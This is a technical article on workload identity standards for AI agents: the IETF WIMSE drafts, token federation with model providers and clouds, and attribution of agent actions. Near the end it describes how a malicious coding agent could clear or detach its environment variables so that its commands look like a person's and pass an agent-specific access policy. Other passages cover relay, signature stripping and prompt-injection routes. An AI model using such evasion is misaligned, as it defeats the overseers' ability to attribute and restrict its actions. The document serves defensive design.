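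### Replay and relay

Both methods let the proxy see the WIT and the proof, and anyone who captures them can try to reuse them. In a replay, the attacker sends a captured request to the same recipient again. In a relay, a recipient forwards the credentials to a different service and poses as the original sender.

An attacker who replays an HTTP-signed request can't change its signed parts. Salowey and Sheffer argue that this reduces the risk somewhat. That is reasonable for a balance check, but replaying a payment request could pay a dishonest supplier twice. A captured WPT is more useful to an attacker because it can be attached to a different body. If the attacker controls the proxy and holds back the original request, the tool won't have received the WPT before, so even a check for repeats won't catch the attack.

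Short expiry times limit both attacks. The tool can also store each WPT identifier or signature nonce until the proof expires, and reject any repeats. The drafts recommend this but don't require it, mainly because large services run as several copies, and sharing one list between them may be difficult. Suppose the payments tool runs as four copies with separate lists, and the proxy chooses which copy receives each request. A compromised proxy could send the €900 payment to all four before the proof expired, and the supplier would receive €3,600. A payments tool should therefore refuse to pay the same invoice twice, even if the second request has valid credentials.

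Nonces also have to be long enough that two honest requests don't get the same one by chance, since the tool would reject the second as a replay. For *n* random nonces of *b* bits, the probability that at least two match is roughly

*n*² / 2^(*b* + 1)

as long as the result is small. The HTTP signature draft requires at least 64 random bits and recommends 96. With a million 64-bit nonces, the chance of a match is about 1 in 37 million. With a billion it rises to about 2.7%, while 96-bit nonces would keep it to about 6 in a trillion. Few services will have a billion live requests in a few minutes, so 64 bits will usually be enough.

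Relay is a particular risk for AI agents because they may call many tools, some less trustworthy than others. Suppose the invoice agent calls a compromised translation tool at https://translate.example.com/mcp. The tool receives the agent's WIT and a fresh proof, and forwards both to the payments tool with a payment in the body. If the proof is an HTTP signature, the payments tool can detect the attack from the changed body alone, but if it is a WPT, the payments tool has to check the audience, which is the translation tool's address rather than its own.

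This defence works only if the payments tool gets its own address from trusted configuration. If it used the Host header of the incoming request, the attacker could set that header to translate.example.com, and the audience would appear to match because both tools use the path /mcp. Both drafts forbid using the Host header in this check.

### Signed responses and the exchange at IETF 126

The invoice agent also needs to know that a response came from the payments tool. If a compromised proxy reports that a successful payment failed, the model may well order the payment again. The WPT has no counterpart for responses, but the HTTP signature draft lets the tool sign its response. The tool signs the status code, the digest of the response body, its own WIT, and the method, path and query of the original request. It also copies the request's nonce into a signed parameter called wimse-req-nonce.

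Without that nonce, the proxy could answer one request with a genuine response to another. Suppose the agent orders two payments, and the tool makes one and refuses the other. Both requests have the same method, path and query, so the proxy could swap the responses and both signatures would still verify. With the nonce, the agent detects that each response belongs to the other request and rejects both.

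Response signatures are optional. At IETF 126 in Vienna in July 2026, Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could exploit this by stripping the signature, according to the IETF's minutes. Yaron Sheffer, one of the draft's two authors, replied that it was a deployment decision, controlled by a configuration parameter. That answer is adequate if the operator has configured the agent to expect signed responses. Without that setting, the agent can't distinguish a stripped response from one that the tool never signed, so the proxy could delete the signature and write anything in the body.

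The next version of the draft added a parameter, wimse-sign-response, that lets the client require a signed response. The invoice agent includes it as the last line of the sample above. The tool must then sign its response or return an error, and the agent must reject an unsigned response. The proxy can't remove the parameter without breaking the request's signature. But if the agent leaves it out and only the tool's own policy requires signing, the proxy can still strip the signature from the response undetected.

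The proxy can also discard a signed response, which leaves the agent unable to tell whether the payment went through. If the model then orders the payment again, the program will sign a new request with a new nonce, and the replay check will accept it. This is another reason for the payments tool to check for duplicate invoices itself.

Signing a response may not be practical when a tool streams its results piece by piece. If the agent has required a signature and the tool can't sign because it is streaming, the tool must return an error. Operators may therefore have to choose between streaming and signed responses for some AI tools.

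### Where the drafts stand

An IETF working group normally issues a last call for comments before it sends a draft onward. An area director, who helps manage the IETF's technical work, then reviews the draft before the wider IETF considers it. IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026) and the minutes report the drafts' status at IETF 126. Information about later versions comes from the drafts themselves.

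| Draft | Position in July 2026 | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Workload Identity Practices | Area director review | 05, in review in July |
| Workload Credentials | Last call | 03, 30 October |
| HTTP Signatures | Authors asked for last call | 08, 20 October, after last call and a further review |
| Workload Proof Token | Authors still revising | 02, 27 August |
| Mutual TLS | Close to last call | 03, 24 October |
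| Workload Identifier | Authors asked for last call | 04, 23 October |
| Architecture | Authors asked for last call | 08, 6 July |

At IETF 126, the authors hoped to finish the credentials and WPT drafts before IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco. On 4 December, two weeks after that meeting, the credentials draft was still with the working group, and its latest version was from 30 October. This also holds up the mutual TLS, WPT and HTTP signature drafts, which depend on the credentials draft, because the IETF doesn't normally publish a standard before the documents it depends on are ready.

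The Workload Identity Certificate is much further along in practice than the Workload Identity Token (WIT). Campbell and colleagues list implementations using the developers' own descriptions, which they did not verify. Defakto Security and Teleport report using the certificate in production, and it is listed as widely used in SPIFFE. The WIT is listed as beta for SPIFFE, alpha for Defakto and only research for Teleport. The April version of the HTTP signature draft listed one implementation, a proof of concept from the company Cofide.

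Developers who adopt the proofs now will probably have to rewrite some code. An invoice agent built to the March version of the WPT draft would put its proof in a header that a payments tool built to the August version doesn't read, and the tool would reject the request. Since April, the HTTP signature draft has also changed how it lists the signed address. Mutual TLS is the safer choice for example.com today wherever the invoice agent can connect directly to the payments tool. If a proxy has to end the connection, the company could test HTTP signatures between programs it controls and can update together.

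## How a workload identity is exchanged for access to clouds and AI services

Example.com can configure its own payments tool to accept SPIFFE or WIMSE credentials, but the invoice agent also calls services that other companies run. It needs a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and it may read invoices from a cloud storage account. These services normally accept only access tokens or keys they issued themselves. An administrator could create an API key and store it where the agent can read it, but that would bring back the first secret.

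Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with a credential exchange. IETF's *Workload Identity* (2024), an early WIMSE draft, describes four steps: the workload gets a credential from its platform, presents it to the outside authorization server, receives an access token, and uses that token to call the service. An administrator must first configure which tokens the service accepts.

### The invoice agent's exchange with OpenAI

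OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* explains how to set up this exchange with JWT-SVIDs. The administrator must specify an issuer, an audience and a subject. The issuer is a web address that identifies who signed the token, and its host name can differ from the trust domain in the SPIFFE ID. A companion program to SPIRE publishes SPIRE's public keys at the issuer's address in the format of OpenID Connect (OIDC), a login standard built on OAuth. OpenAI uses only the published keys, without any login.

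Adapted to example.com, the token and the matching configuration might look like this:

```
Token (signed by example.com's SPIRE server)
  iss : https://spire-oidc.example.com
  aud : https://api.openai.com/v1
  sub : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent
  iat : 09:00
  exp : 09:05

Identity provider (configured at OpenAI)
  issuer          : https://spire-oidc.example.com
  audience        : https://api.openai.com/v1

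Service account mapping (configured at OpenAI)
  sub             : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent
  project         : accounts-payable
  service account : invoice-agent
  permissions     : api.model.request
```

The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The invoice agent asks the SPIRE node agent for a JWT-SVID with OpenAI's audience.
2. It sends the token to OpenAI, along with the IDs of the identity provider and the service account it wants to use.
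3. OpenAI verifies the signature with the issuer's public keys and checks the issuer, audience and expiry.
4. OpenAI compares the token with the mappings for that provider and service account. Exactly one must match.
5. OpenAI returns an access token for the service account, limited to the permissions in the mapping.
6. The invoice agent sends the access token with its requests to the model, and repeats the exchange when it needs a new one.

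OpenAI downloads the issuer's keys over the web, a method that the WIMSE credentials draft dropped in October. The method is safe here because the administrator has already registered the issuer's address. If an attacker sets up a different issuer and signs a token in the invoice agent's name, OpenAI will reject the token.

A company that doesn't want to publish its keys can upload them to OpenAI instead. It then has to upload each new key before SPIRE starts signing with it, which is only practical with automation because SPIRE's signing keys last 24 hours by default. Publishing the keys has a smaller drawback, which is that OpenAI keeps its downloaded copy for ten minutes, according to its main guide, *Workload identity federation*. OpenAI could therefore keep accepting a stolen signing key for that long after example.com withdrew it.

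### How a loose rule admits the wrong workload

Both OpenAI and Anthropic let an administrator end a subject with an asterisk, which matches any text from that point on. This is convenient when several workloads need the same access. Suppose the sub-agent has its own SPIFFE ID, and an administrator loosens the rule to let it in. These are some of the patterns they might write:

| Subject in the rule | What else it admits |
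|---|---|
| spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent | No other SPIFFE ID |
| spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent* | A test version called invoice-agent-test |
| spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/* | Every service account in the finance namespace, including future ones |
| spiffe://example.com/ns/finance* | Workloads in a separate namespace called finance-sandbox |

The last pattern is the easiest to get wrong because the service only compares text, while an administrator may read the pattern as "the finance namespace". Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* recommends the full SPIFFE ID for a single workload, and a wider pattern only if every workload under that path should share a service account.

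Requiring an exact subject still allows access by every process that SPIRE gives that name. OpenAI warns that any process able to fetch a workload's JWT-SVID can try to exchange it. In the usual setup, a helper program writes the token to a file for the workload, so any other process that can read the file can use the token too. If the invoice agent runs model-written code in the same pod, that code could probably get its own OpenAI access token.

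A loose rule does more harm when many companies share an issuer. Example.com's SPIRE server signs tokens only for its own trust domain, but GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code, uses one issuer for many organizations. A pattern such as repo:my-org* would match both my-org and a stranger's my-org-2. OpenAI's sample rule for GitHub avoids this by including the full repository name. It also requires the main branch, because otherwise anyone who can run a workflow on a test branch could get the same access.

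Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta that runs AI agents in Slack channels, has the same problem with the roles reversed. Anthropic signs the tokens, and the customer's cloud or gateway checks them. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* says that one issuer serves every Claude Tag customer and that all tokens meant for Amazon Web Services (AWS) have the same audience. If example.com's rule at AWS checked only the issuer and audience, another company's agent would pass. The rule must also check the subject, which includes the customer's organization ID. Anthropic notes that standard token libraries don't do this automatically.

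Anthropic's API guards against part of this mistake by rejecting any rule that checks only the audience, according to Anthropic's *WIF reference*. But the API can't detect whether a subject pattern is broader than the administrator intended.

### The major clouds

The major clouds can issue workload tokens and accept them from elsewhere. On Google Cloud, a program can request a signed token from the metadata server, a local service that provides information about the machine. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains that Anthropic can verify this token without extra configuration at Google. AWS has a service for issuing tokens to outside parties, and Azure issues them to its managed identities, which are accounts attached to a program or machine. All three run Kubernetes clusters whose service account tokens can serve the same purpose. An invoice agent on any of these clouds could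 therefore use federation without SPIRE.

The clouds differ in what an administrator can check on an incoming token. For a Claude Tag token, an AWS trust policy can check only the subject and audience. Google Cloud's equivalent, an attribute condition, can also check the claim containing the customer's organization ID. Microsoft's system also accepts outside workloads, and its *Workload identities* (2026) gives the example of GitHub Actions accessing an Azure subscription.

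Federation is used well beyond trials. InfoQ's *Eliminating Long-Lived Credentials in GCP with Workload Identity Federation* describes a rollout to more than 120 Google Cloud projects, where administrators now configure trust instead of managing secret keys. This leaves fewer secrets that can leak, but a configuration mistake can do as much damage as a leaked key.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic differ

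The model providers adopted federation more recently. At a WIMSE meeting on 3 June 2026, Pieter Kasselman welcomed announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic and was glad that the API key "anti-pattern" was not spreading (IETF chat log, 2026). Anthropic introduced service accounts alongside federation, which can give each workload its own identity and audit trail instead of a shared API key, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*.

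The two services work in much the same way, but some differences affect security:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a rule | OpenAI finds the mapping for the requested provider and service account | The workload specifies the rule |
| Access token lifetime | Never outlives the workload's token | Up to twice the remaining life of the workload's token, within the rule's limit |
| Reusing a workload's token | Recommends short lifetimes to limit replay | Allows one exchange per token by default, if the token has a unique ID |
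| X.509 certificates | Accepted through a separate route | Not accepted |

The lifetime rule determines how quickly example.com can cut off access. If a workload's token has *r* seconds left and the rule's limit is *L* seconds, Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* gives the access token's lifetime as the smaller of *L* and 2*r*, with a minimum of 60 seconds. If the invoice agent exchanges a new five-minute JWT-SVID at 9:00 and an administrator deletes its registration entry a moment later, its OpenAI access token expires by 9:05, but its Anthropic token can last until 9:10.

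Anthropic's single-use check stops a thief from exchanging a token that the invoice agent has already exchanged. If the thief exchanges it first, the agent's attempt fails, and the failure appears in the account's history. But the same error appears when a program retries with an old token, so an administrator could easily dismiss it. The check has no effect on tokens without a unique ID, such as OpenAI's sample JWT-SVID.

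Administrators can also give the access token more permissions than the agent needs. If they leave the permissions blank in an OpenAI mapping, the token gets all of the service account's permissions. Anthropic's default scope gives the token the same access as an ordinary API key for the workspace, including stored files. An invoice agent that only needs to query a model could use Anthropic's narrower inference scope.

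An old API key can also prevent federation from being used. Anthropic's software libraries use a key in the ANTHROPIC_API_KEY environment variable before they try federation, so a company could set up every federation rule correctly and still be using the static key, with no error to reveal it. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, uses federation over an API key if either of its two federation variables is present.

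### When a key-bound identity becomes a bearer token

The exchange can also leave an agent with a weaker credential. The invoice agent may hold an X509-SVID, which is useless without its private key, but Anthropic and the OpenAI exchange described above accept only JWT-SVIDs, which are bearer tokens. The agent must therefore request a JWT-SVID from SPIRE and exchange it for an access token, which at Anthropic is always another bearer token. Anyone who copies either token can use it without the agent's private key until it expires.

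OpenAI's separate route for X.509 certificates keeps more of the protection. The workload presents its certificate to get an access token and must present a certificate again with each request to the model, so a thief who finds only the access token in a log can't use it. But OpenAI's guide requires "an accepted client certificate", which may not have to be the one used to get the token. If a different one works, a compromised email tool at example.com with its own accepted certificate could use a token stolen from the invoice agent.

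OAuth can bind an access token to a key, so this weakness isn't inherent in federation. Until the model providers require such binding, short token lifetimes are the main protection.

### The OAuth requests behind the exchange

Two OAuth standards cover this kind of exchange. RFC 7523, published in 2015, defines the JWT grant. In OAuth, a grant is whatever entitles a program to an access token, such as proof that Ana approved the request. With a JWT grant, the signed JWT is itself the entitlement. RFC 8693, published in 2020, defines a more general token exchange. The main fields of the two requests look like this:

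```
JWT grant (RFC 7523)
  grant_type         : urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
  assertion          : the invoice agent's JWT-SVID

Token exchange (RFC 8693)
  grant_type         : urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
  subject_token      : the invoice agent's JWT-SVID
  subject_token_type : urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
  audience           : the service that will receive the new token
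```

With RFC 8693, the incoming token doesn't have to be a JWT, and the workload can request a particular type of token in return. It can also send a second token to identify a party acting for the party identified by the first. Two services can therefore both follow the standard and still expect different requests. In the *WIMSE Interim* notes (Stride and Richer, 2026), Brian Campbell describes token exchange as "fairly abstract but useful" and suggests that narrower specifications could build on it.

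One such specification, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), combines the two requests. An application first uses token exchange to get a JWT from its company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in. It then presents the JWT as a grant to an outside service that already trusts that provider.

RFC 7523 also lets an OAuth client, a program that requests access tokens, authenticate itself with a JWT instead of a client secret. The JWT shows which program is making the request, but the program still needs a grant to get access. The invoice agent could authenticate itself with a JWT and use Ana's approval as the grant.

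An OAuth working group draft, *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication*, applies this to SPIFFE, so that a workload can authenticate with an SVID instead of a client secret. According to the IETF's minutes, one participant at IETF 126 pointed out that the draft had started to use the Workload Identity Token. That token would be an improvement over a JWT-SVID because it requires proof of possession, though the access token returned could still be a bearer token.

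### Rules for thousands of AI agents

These methods work well when a company has a few dozen long-lived programs and an administrator writes a rule for each. AI agents can be far more numerous. A Claude Tag agent belongs to one Slack channel, and if somebody deletes and recreates the channel, it gets a new agent with a new ID. If example.com had 400 such agents and each needed five outside services, administrators would have to maintain 2,000 permissions and update them whenever a channel changed.

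Anthropic lets Claude Tag customers either list the exact subject of every AI agent they trust or accept any subject that starts with their organization's prefix. Listing exact subjects is safer but requires constant updating. Accepting the prefix requires no updates, but it gives an AI agent in the office-party channel the same access as one in the finance channel.

OpenAI's mappings involve a similar choice. OpenAI allows only one mapping for each combination of identity provider and service account, so an administrator can't add a second one for another SPIFFE ID. They can instead create another service account, use a wildcard, or write an expression that checks the subject against a list. The list keeps the rule exact, but someone has to edit it for every new agent.

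*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) argues that companies generally avoid this work by sharing one credential among all their AI agents, so the outside service can't tell which agent did what. The person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use, and waiting for an administrator defeats the purpose of creating the agent quickly. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, gives no figures for how common credential sharing is, but the practice follows naturally from the rules.

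### Trusting the platform once

Carleton's draft proposes that an outside service trust an AI agent platform once and then accept agents it has never seen. Suppose example.com moves its agents to a hosted platform, and the invoice agent needs to use another company's accounting service. An administrator registers the platform's issuer with the accounting service and decides which permissions to grant for properties such as a group or role. After that, employees can create agents on the platform without contacting the administrator or the accounting service.

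When the invoice agent first needs access, the platform signs a JWT for it. Adapted from the August version of the draft, its main claims might be:

```
iss       : https://example-com.agents.platform.example
sub       : wimse://example-com.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e
aud       : https://as.accounting.example
iat       : 09:00
exp       : 09:05
name      : Invoice Agent
namespace : example-com/finance
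groups    : accounts-payable
roles     : payer
```

The agent sends this JWT as a grant under RFC 7523. The accounting service's authorization server checks the signature and issuer, and it must not reject the agent just because the ID is new. It then uses the agent's properties to decide what access to grant. For instance, the administrator could let any agent with the payer role in the accounts-payable group create payments, while others could only read reports. An agent whose properties match none of the rules could be accepted but have no permissions.

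The ID at the end of the subject is deliberately meaningless. The platform can never change it or give it to another AI agent, and the service must not look for patterns in it. These rules prevent the wildcard mistakes described above and let anyone reading the service's logs tell the invoice agent from others with the same role. The name is only for people to read. If it affected access, anyone who could rename an AI agent could give it more access.

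Carleton published the first version alone on 3 August 2026. The 2 November version adds Nick Steele of OpenAI, Aaron Parecki of Okta, Arndt Schwenkschuster of Defakto Security and Campbell of Ping Identity as authors. It keeps the central idea but applies it to hosted workloads in general, with AI agents as the main example. Both versions describe the proposal as early and exploratory, and neither commits the authors' employers to it. The proposal is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted.

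### What the service gives up

Under ordinary federation, someone at example.com has to approve a workload, or a pattern that covers it, before it can get access. Under the new grant, the accounting service has no record of an AI agent until the agent requests access. Whoever can set the agent's properties on the platform effectively decides what it may do. If any employee can create an AI agent and give it the payer role, any employee can give an AI agent access to payments. Whoever can write registration entries is a similar weak point in SPIRE.

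The service also has to trust the platform. An intruder who obtained the platform's signing key for example.com could invent any number of AI agents, with any role, and the service would accept them all. The August version limits the damage by requiring a separate issuer for each customer, so a token signed for one company can't pass as another's. Claude Tag doesn't meet that requirement because all its customers share an issuer. Its tokens also have no group or role claims, so a service couldn't use them for the kind of decision Carleton describes.

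An AI agent can keep its access for a while after it is retired. When example.com retires the invoice agent, the platform stops signing tokens for it, but nothing notifies the accounting service. The agent could exchange its last JWT just before it expires and then use the new access token for its full lifetime. With the five-minute JWT above and a one-hour access token, access could continue for up to 65 minutes. To end it sooner, somebody would have to have the accounting service block the agent's ID.

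The August version leaves several problems unsolved. The JWT is a bearer token, and the draft lists proof of possession as work still to do, along with most of the security considerations and an explanation of how the method relates to SPIFFE and the Workload Identity Token. Some cloud services can check only a token's subject and audience, so they can't use properties. The draft also leaves out any check of the software an AI agent is running.

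The most important omission for the invoice agent is Ana, because both versions cover only workloads acting on their own behalf. The accounting service would see that an AI agent with the payer role is requesting a payment, but not whether an employee asked for it. The grant is meant to work alongside other methods that identify the user, and it leaves the details to them.

### A case for common rules

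Carleton objects in the draft that existing federation systems each define claims and policies in their own way. The WIMSE chairs had raised a similar concern in July. In their slides for IETF 126, they summarized the common need as "I have a JWT, I want an access token" and listed three ways vendors meet it: the JWT grant, token exchange, and their own interfaces. They asked whether WIMSE should take on the problem.

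Near the end of that meeting, Justin Richer, one of the chairs, said that the three implementations were "not homogeneous" and that the group should look into it. He was probably referring to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake. Participants had shared the three companies' federation guides at the June meeting. WIMSE was not working on federation at the time, and the chairs wanted to finish the group's existing drafts first.

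A shared request format would save developers some work, but it wouldn't remove the differences that matter most for security. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept identical requests and still have different rules for how long an access token lasts or whether a workload can exchange the same token twice. A useful common specification would have to set those rules and define how a service should match a subject, since the same pattern can be safe with example.com's own issuer and dangerous with an issuer that thousands of companies share.

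## Which agent an identity names

Registration entries and federation rules refer to a workload by name, but the standards don't specify how much a name covers. A name such as spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent could cover one process, ten copies of it, or every conversation those copies hold. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) lets the issuer decide. Its sample names include one for a service's role, one for a single running copy of the service, which ends in a random ID, and one for a version of its code, which ends in a hash. All are valid, and a recipient can't reliably tell which kind it has received, because each trust domain decides what its paths mean.

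### What SPIRE can distinguish

People at example.com could use "the invoice agent" to mean any of the first five things in this table, and the sixth is the sub-agent.

| Level | At example.com | What SPIRE can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The agent's code, instructions, model and tools | The container image or program file, but not instructions loaded later |
| Deployment | The agent as installed in the finance namespace | The namespace and service account |
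| Replica | One of ten identical copies running at once | The pod's unique ID |
| Session | One conversation with Ana | Nothing, unless the session has its own pod or process |
| Task | Paying this month's suppliers | Nothing, unless the task has its own pod or process |
| Sub-agent | The AI agent that reads the invoices | Nothing, unless it runs separately and has different selectors |

SPIRE inspects a process from outside, so it can distinguish only what the operating system or Kubernetes already separates. A conversation is data in a program's memory or in a database, so no selector describes it.

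These levels don't fit neatly inside one another. Ana's first message might go to replica 3 and her second to replica 7, which loads the conversation from a shared database. One conversation can include several tasks, and a long task can move to another replica if the first one crashes. So knowing which replica sent a request doesn't always reveal which conversation led to it.

A sub-agent is often a second loop inside the same program, with its own instructions and context. As a result, Karthik Rampalli said at IETF 126, all the requests seem to the receiving service to come from the orchestrator. According to the IETF's minutes, another participant asked how a sub-agent could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Sharing it is easy inside one program, because both loops run in the process that holds the key.

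Example.com can avoid this by running the sub-agent in its own pod under a service account called invoice-reader. One registration entry, written in advance, would cover every sub-agent that does this job. The payments tool could then reject all requests from invoice-reader, which doesn't need to make payments.

### Ten replicas with one name

Suppose example.com runs ten replicas of the invoice agent. All ten match the same registration entry and get the same SPIFFE ID. The node agent creates one key pair per entry, so replicas on the same machine also share a private key and certificate. Ten replicas on four machines would present only four certificates, so a log that recorded each certificate would not show which replica sent a request. Workload identity can distinguish thousands of instances of one AI agent without enrolling each of them, as Otsuka and colleagues write, but only if the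 issuer gives each instance its own ID or certificate, which does not happen with the sample entry.

Copies of an ordinary service share a name by design. An IETF draft on replicated workloads describes the copies as sharing code, security-sensitive configuration and other properties that matter for compliance. If example.com ran ten copies of a conventional billing program, any of them would handle a given request the same way, so an auditor would rarely care which one handled it.

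Solo.io, a company that sells networking software for Kubernetes, argues in *Agent Identity and Access Management* that every replica of an AI agent needs its own identity, with a name ending in something like instance/001. Its example is a trading agent with several replicas, one of which starts buying cryptocurrency at three in the morning. The replica has valid credentials and permission to make the purchases, but its accumulated context has led it to a strategy that the other replicas don't follow. If the replicas share a name, an auditor who has only that name can't tell which one made the trades.

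The argument is convincing about the audit problem, but less so about the solution. Conventional programs also hold different data for different users, but an AI agent's context affects which action it takes, so the auditor needs to find that context. If each replica builds up its own memory over several weeks, the auditor can use the replica's name to find it. If the replicas load conversations from a shared database, replica 4 differs from replica 7 only while it handles a request, and its name mainly helps the auditor choose which logs to read, which may cover dozens of conversations.

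Finer names also do little for authorization. The article leaves the question of how to write access policies for identities that appear on the fly for a later post. The payments tool could accept any name that starts with the invoice agent's path, but that would give all ten replicas the same access as before. It would also bring back the risks of loose patterns, and Rosomakho and Salowey advise against prefix matching unless a policy explicitly calls for it. In an emergency, a name for each replica would let an administrator block replica 4 and leave the other nine running. But if a malicious invoice in a shared conversation caused the emergency, replica 7 could load the same conversation a minute later.

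### Session and task as separate claims

Rosomakho and Salowey allow instances to share a name when the issuer intends recipients to treat them as the same workload for authentication, authorization and auditing. The invoice agent's replicas meet only part of that test, because the payments tool should give them all the same access but an auditor may need to distinguish between them, or between their sessions. According to the minutes of IETF 124, one participant argued that instances of a workload might differ and that the credential had to convey the difference.

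The credential could convey it without a longer name. The invoice agent could keep one stable name for access decisions and send the other details in separate fields, which the payments tool would write to its log:

```
workload : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent
replica  : 4
session  : 5521
task     : supplier-payments-december
```

This would let an administrator write one exact rule for the invoice agent and let an auditor search for session 5521 across all ten replicas.

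The WIMSE group debated a similar question before it took up AI agents. Ladd (2024), in *What is an identity and section 3.2.1 of draft-ietf-wimse-arch*, used a herd of cows to compare two kinds of identity. The name Bessie identifies one cow without describing it, while a list of attributes describes the cow but is awkward to use as a name. Ladd argued that people can only write readable policies around simple names, and asked the group to choose between a plain identifier and a "grab bag" of attested attributes. A design can include both if it puts the attributes in claims separate from the name.

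Several proposals for AI agents already work this way. Carleton's draft has an agent ID that never changes and an optional claim, ctx, for the place where the agent is working, such as a chat channel. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes Ashay Raut's proposal, *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, which puts the agent's identity in one claim and its operating constraints in another. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to include separate identifiers for the agent and for the transaction or request.

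How far to trust these claims depends on who supplies them. SPIRE can attest the workload's name, but it has no information about session 5521, so the invoice agent's own program has to supply that number. The program can stop a proxy from altering the number undetected by including it in an HTTP signature. The payments tool can then verify that the invoice agent sent the number, but not that the number is right. This is enough for most investigations, because the program assigns session numbers without input from the model. An attacker who controlled the program could attach a payment to any session. Giving each session its own SPIFFE ID inside the same process wouldn't help, because the attacker could use any of those credentials.

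### One process with many agents

A hosting program might run the invoice agent, a travel agent and a recruitment agent in a single process that serves hundreds of employees. The kernel would report the same process ID whichever AI agent opened the Workload API socket, and the node agent would find the same selectors.

An administrator could still create a registration entry for each of the three agents. The process would match all three entries, so SPIRE would give it all three SVIDs, and the hosting program would choose which one to use for each request. The payments tool could then accept only the invoice agent's name, and a prompt injection aimed at the recruitment agent couldn't lead to a payment as long as the hosting program chose the right SVID. But the separation depends entirely on that program. A bug that mixed up two conversations could send a recruitment request under the invoice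 agent's name, and an intruder in the process would hold all three keys.

If Ana and a colleague both talk to the invoice agent in this process, SPIRE can't distinguish their conversations either. The hosting program has to keep each person's data and permissions separate. A flaw in that program could let one employee's request use another's access, and the workload credential wouldn't show it.

Separate processes or pods would let SPIRE enforce the boundary. Running one for every conversation could be expensive, since many would sit idle most of the time, waiting for a person to reply. Example.com could instead draw the boundary where a mix-up would do the most damage. It might run the invoice agent, which can move money, in its own pod and leave the travel and recruitment agents together if they can only search for information.

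When another company runs the hosting program, customers usually can't see how the program divides the work. Under Carleton's draft, a service that accepts the platform's signed statement about an agent also relies on the platform to keep its agents separate from one another.

### A coding agent on an employee's laptop

Suppose Ana also writes scripts for the accounts department and uses a coding agent on a laptop. The agent runs commands under Ana's user account, with access to Ana's files and cloud login. If a storage bucket disappears, either Ana or the agent may have run the command that deleted it. In both cases the operating system would show the same account running the same AWS command-line program, and SPIRE's Unix attestor would find the same selectors.

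Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration that tries to distinguish the two. It uses a new AWS feature that copies details from an outside identity provider's token into CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests. On Ana's laptop it would work like this:

1. The coding agent runs an AWS command, which calls a credential program on the laptop.
2. The credential program looks for environment variables that coding agents set when they start other programs. Claude Code sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID, for example, and Codex sets CODEX_THREAD_ID.
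3. The credential program sends its findings to the company's identity provider. App Attest, a feature that Apple added in macOS 27, lets the provider verify that the request came from an unmodified copy of the program.
4. The identity provider signs a token that names Ana as the user and lists the coding agent and its session in separate claims.
5. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials and records the claims in CloudTrail.

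Adapted from Steele's sample, the main parts of the log entry might be:

```
subject        : ana
agent          : codex
agent_session  : 01a23088-452b...
device_serial  : J67WRH06T2
agent_evidence : env
```

The last line records that the evidence for an AI agent came from environment variables. App Attest makes that evidence somewhat stronger, because the coding agent can't replace the credential program with one that gives false answers. The demonstration also encrypts stored credentials differently depending on whether the program detected an agent, which should stop a coding agent from reusing credentials that Ana obtained in person.

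But App Attest doesn't show that the variables are correct. The coding agent starts the command, so it chooses the command's environment variables. Steele acknowledges that a malicious agent could start the command with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process. Some build tools also clear the environment for unrelated reasons, so an agent's command could look like Ana's without anyone intending it. Ana could also set CODEX_THREAD_ID by hand before deleting the bucket, and the log would then attribute the deletion to the coding agent.

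Finding one of these variables is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI agent was involved, since the common coding agents set them openly and few people would bother to fake one, but a missing variable is only weak evidence that a person acted. Steele suggests a policy that lets a person read certain files but refuses the same request from an agent acting on the person's behalf. Under that policy, a coding agent would gain access if the variable were removed.

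A safer policy would treat every request from the laptop as coming from an AI agent, and require proof of a person's presence for anything more sensitive. Steele mentions Touch ID, the Mac's fingerprint check, as a possible addition. That would show that Ana had approved the request, though she might approve the coding agent's request without reading it closely.

Steele describes the project as a way to improve operations, not to lock a laptop down. He says that an AI wrote all the code and that nobody has reviewed it closely. The project looks useful for finding out which conversation led to a missing bucket. To enforce a boundary, example.com would have to run the coding agent in a way the operating system can distinguish, such as under a separate user account or in a virtual machine. The agent would then lose its easy access to Ana's files, which is much of the reason for running it on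 the laptop.

At the WIMSE group's June meeting, Yaroslav Rosomakho suggested using device management software to check employees' machines before issuing credentials, according to Stride and Richer. The check would show that the laptop belonged to example.com and met its security rules, but it wouldn't distinguish Ana from the coding agent, because both use the same laptop.

### What finer names would cost

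Lombardo, an AIMS author, writes that most AI agents run for seconds or minutes, but gives no measurements. A definition in the slides for IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* allowed for even shorter-lived workloads, which exist for a fraction of a second.

If every AI agent gets its own SPIFFE ID, the number of new identities depends on how many agents run at once and how long each one lasts. For *N* agents running at any moment, with an average life of *T* seconds, the rate is

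*N* / *T* new identities per second

If example.com runs 10,000 agents at a time and each lives for 30 seconds, it needs 10,000 / 30, or about 333, new identities per second, which is 28.8 million a day. The rate depends heavily on lifetime. If the agents lasted five minutes, example.com would need about 33 new identities per second, and if they lasted a month, as some of the agents in Carleton's draft might, it would need one about every four minutes.

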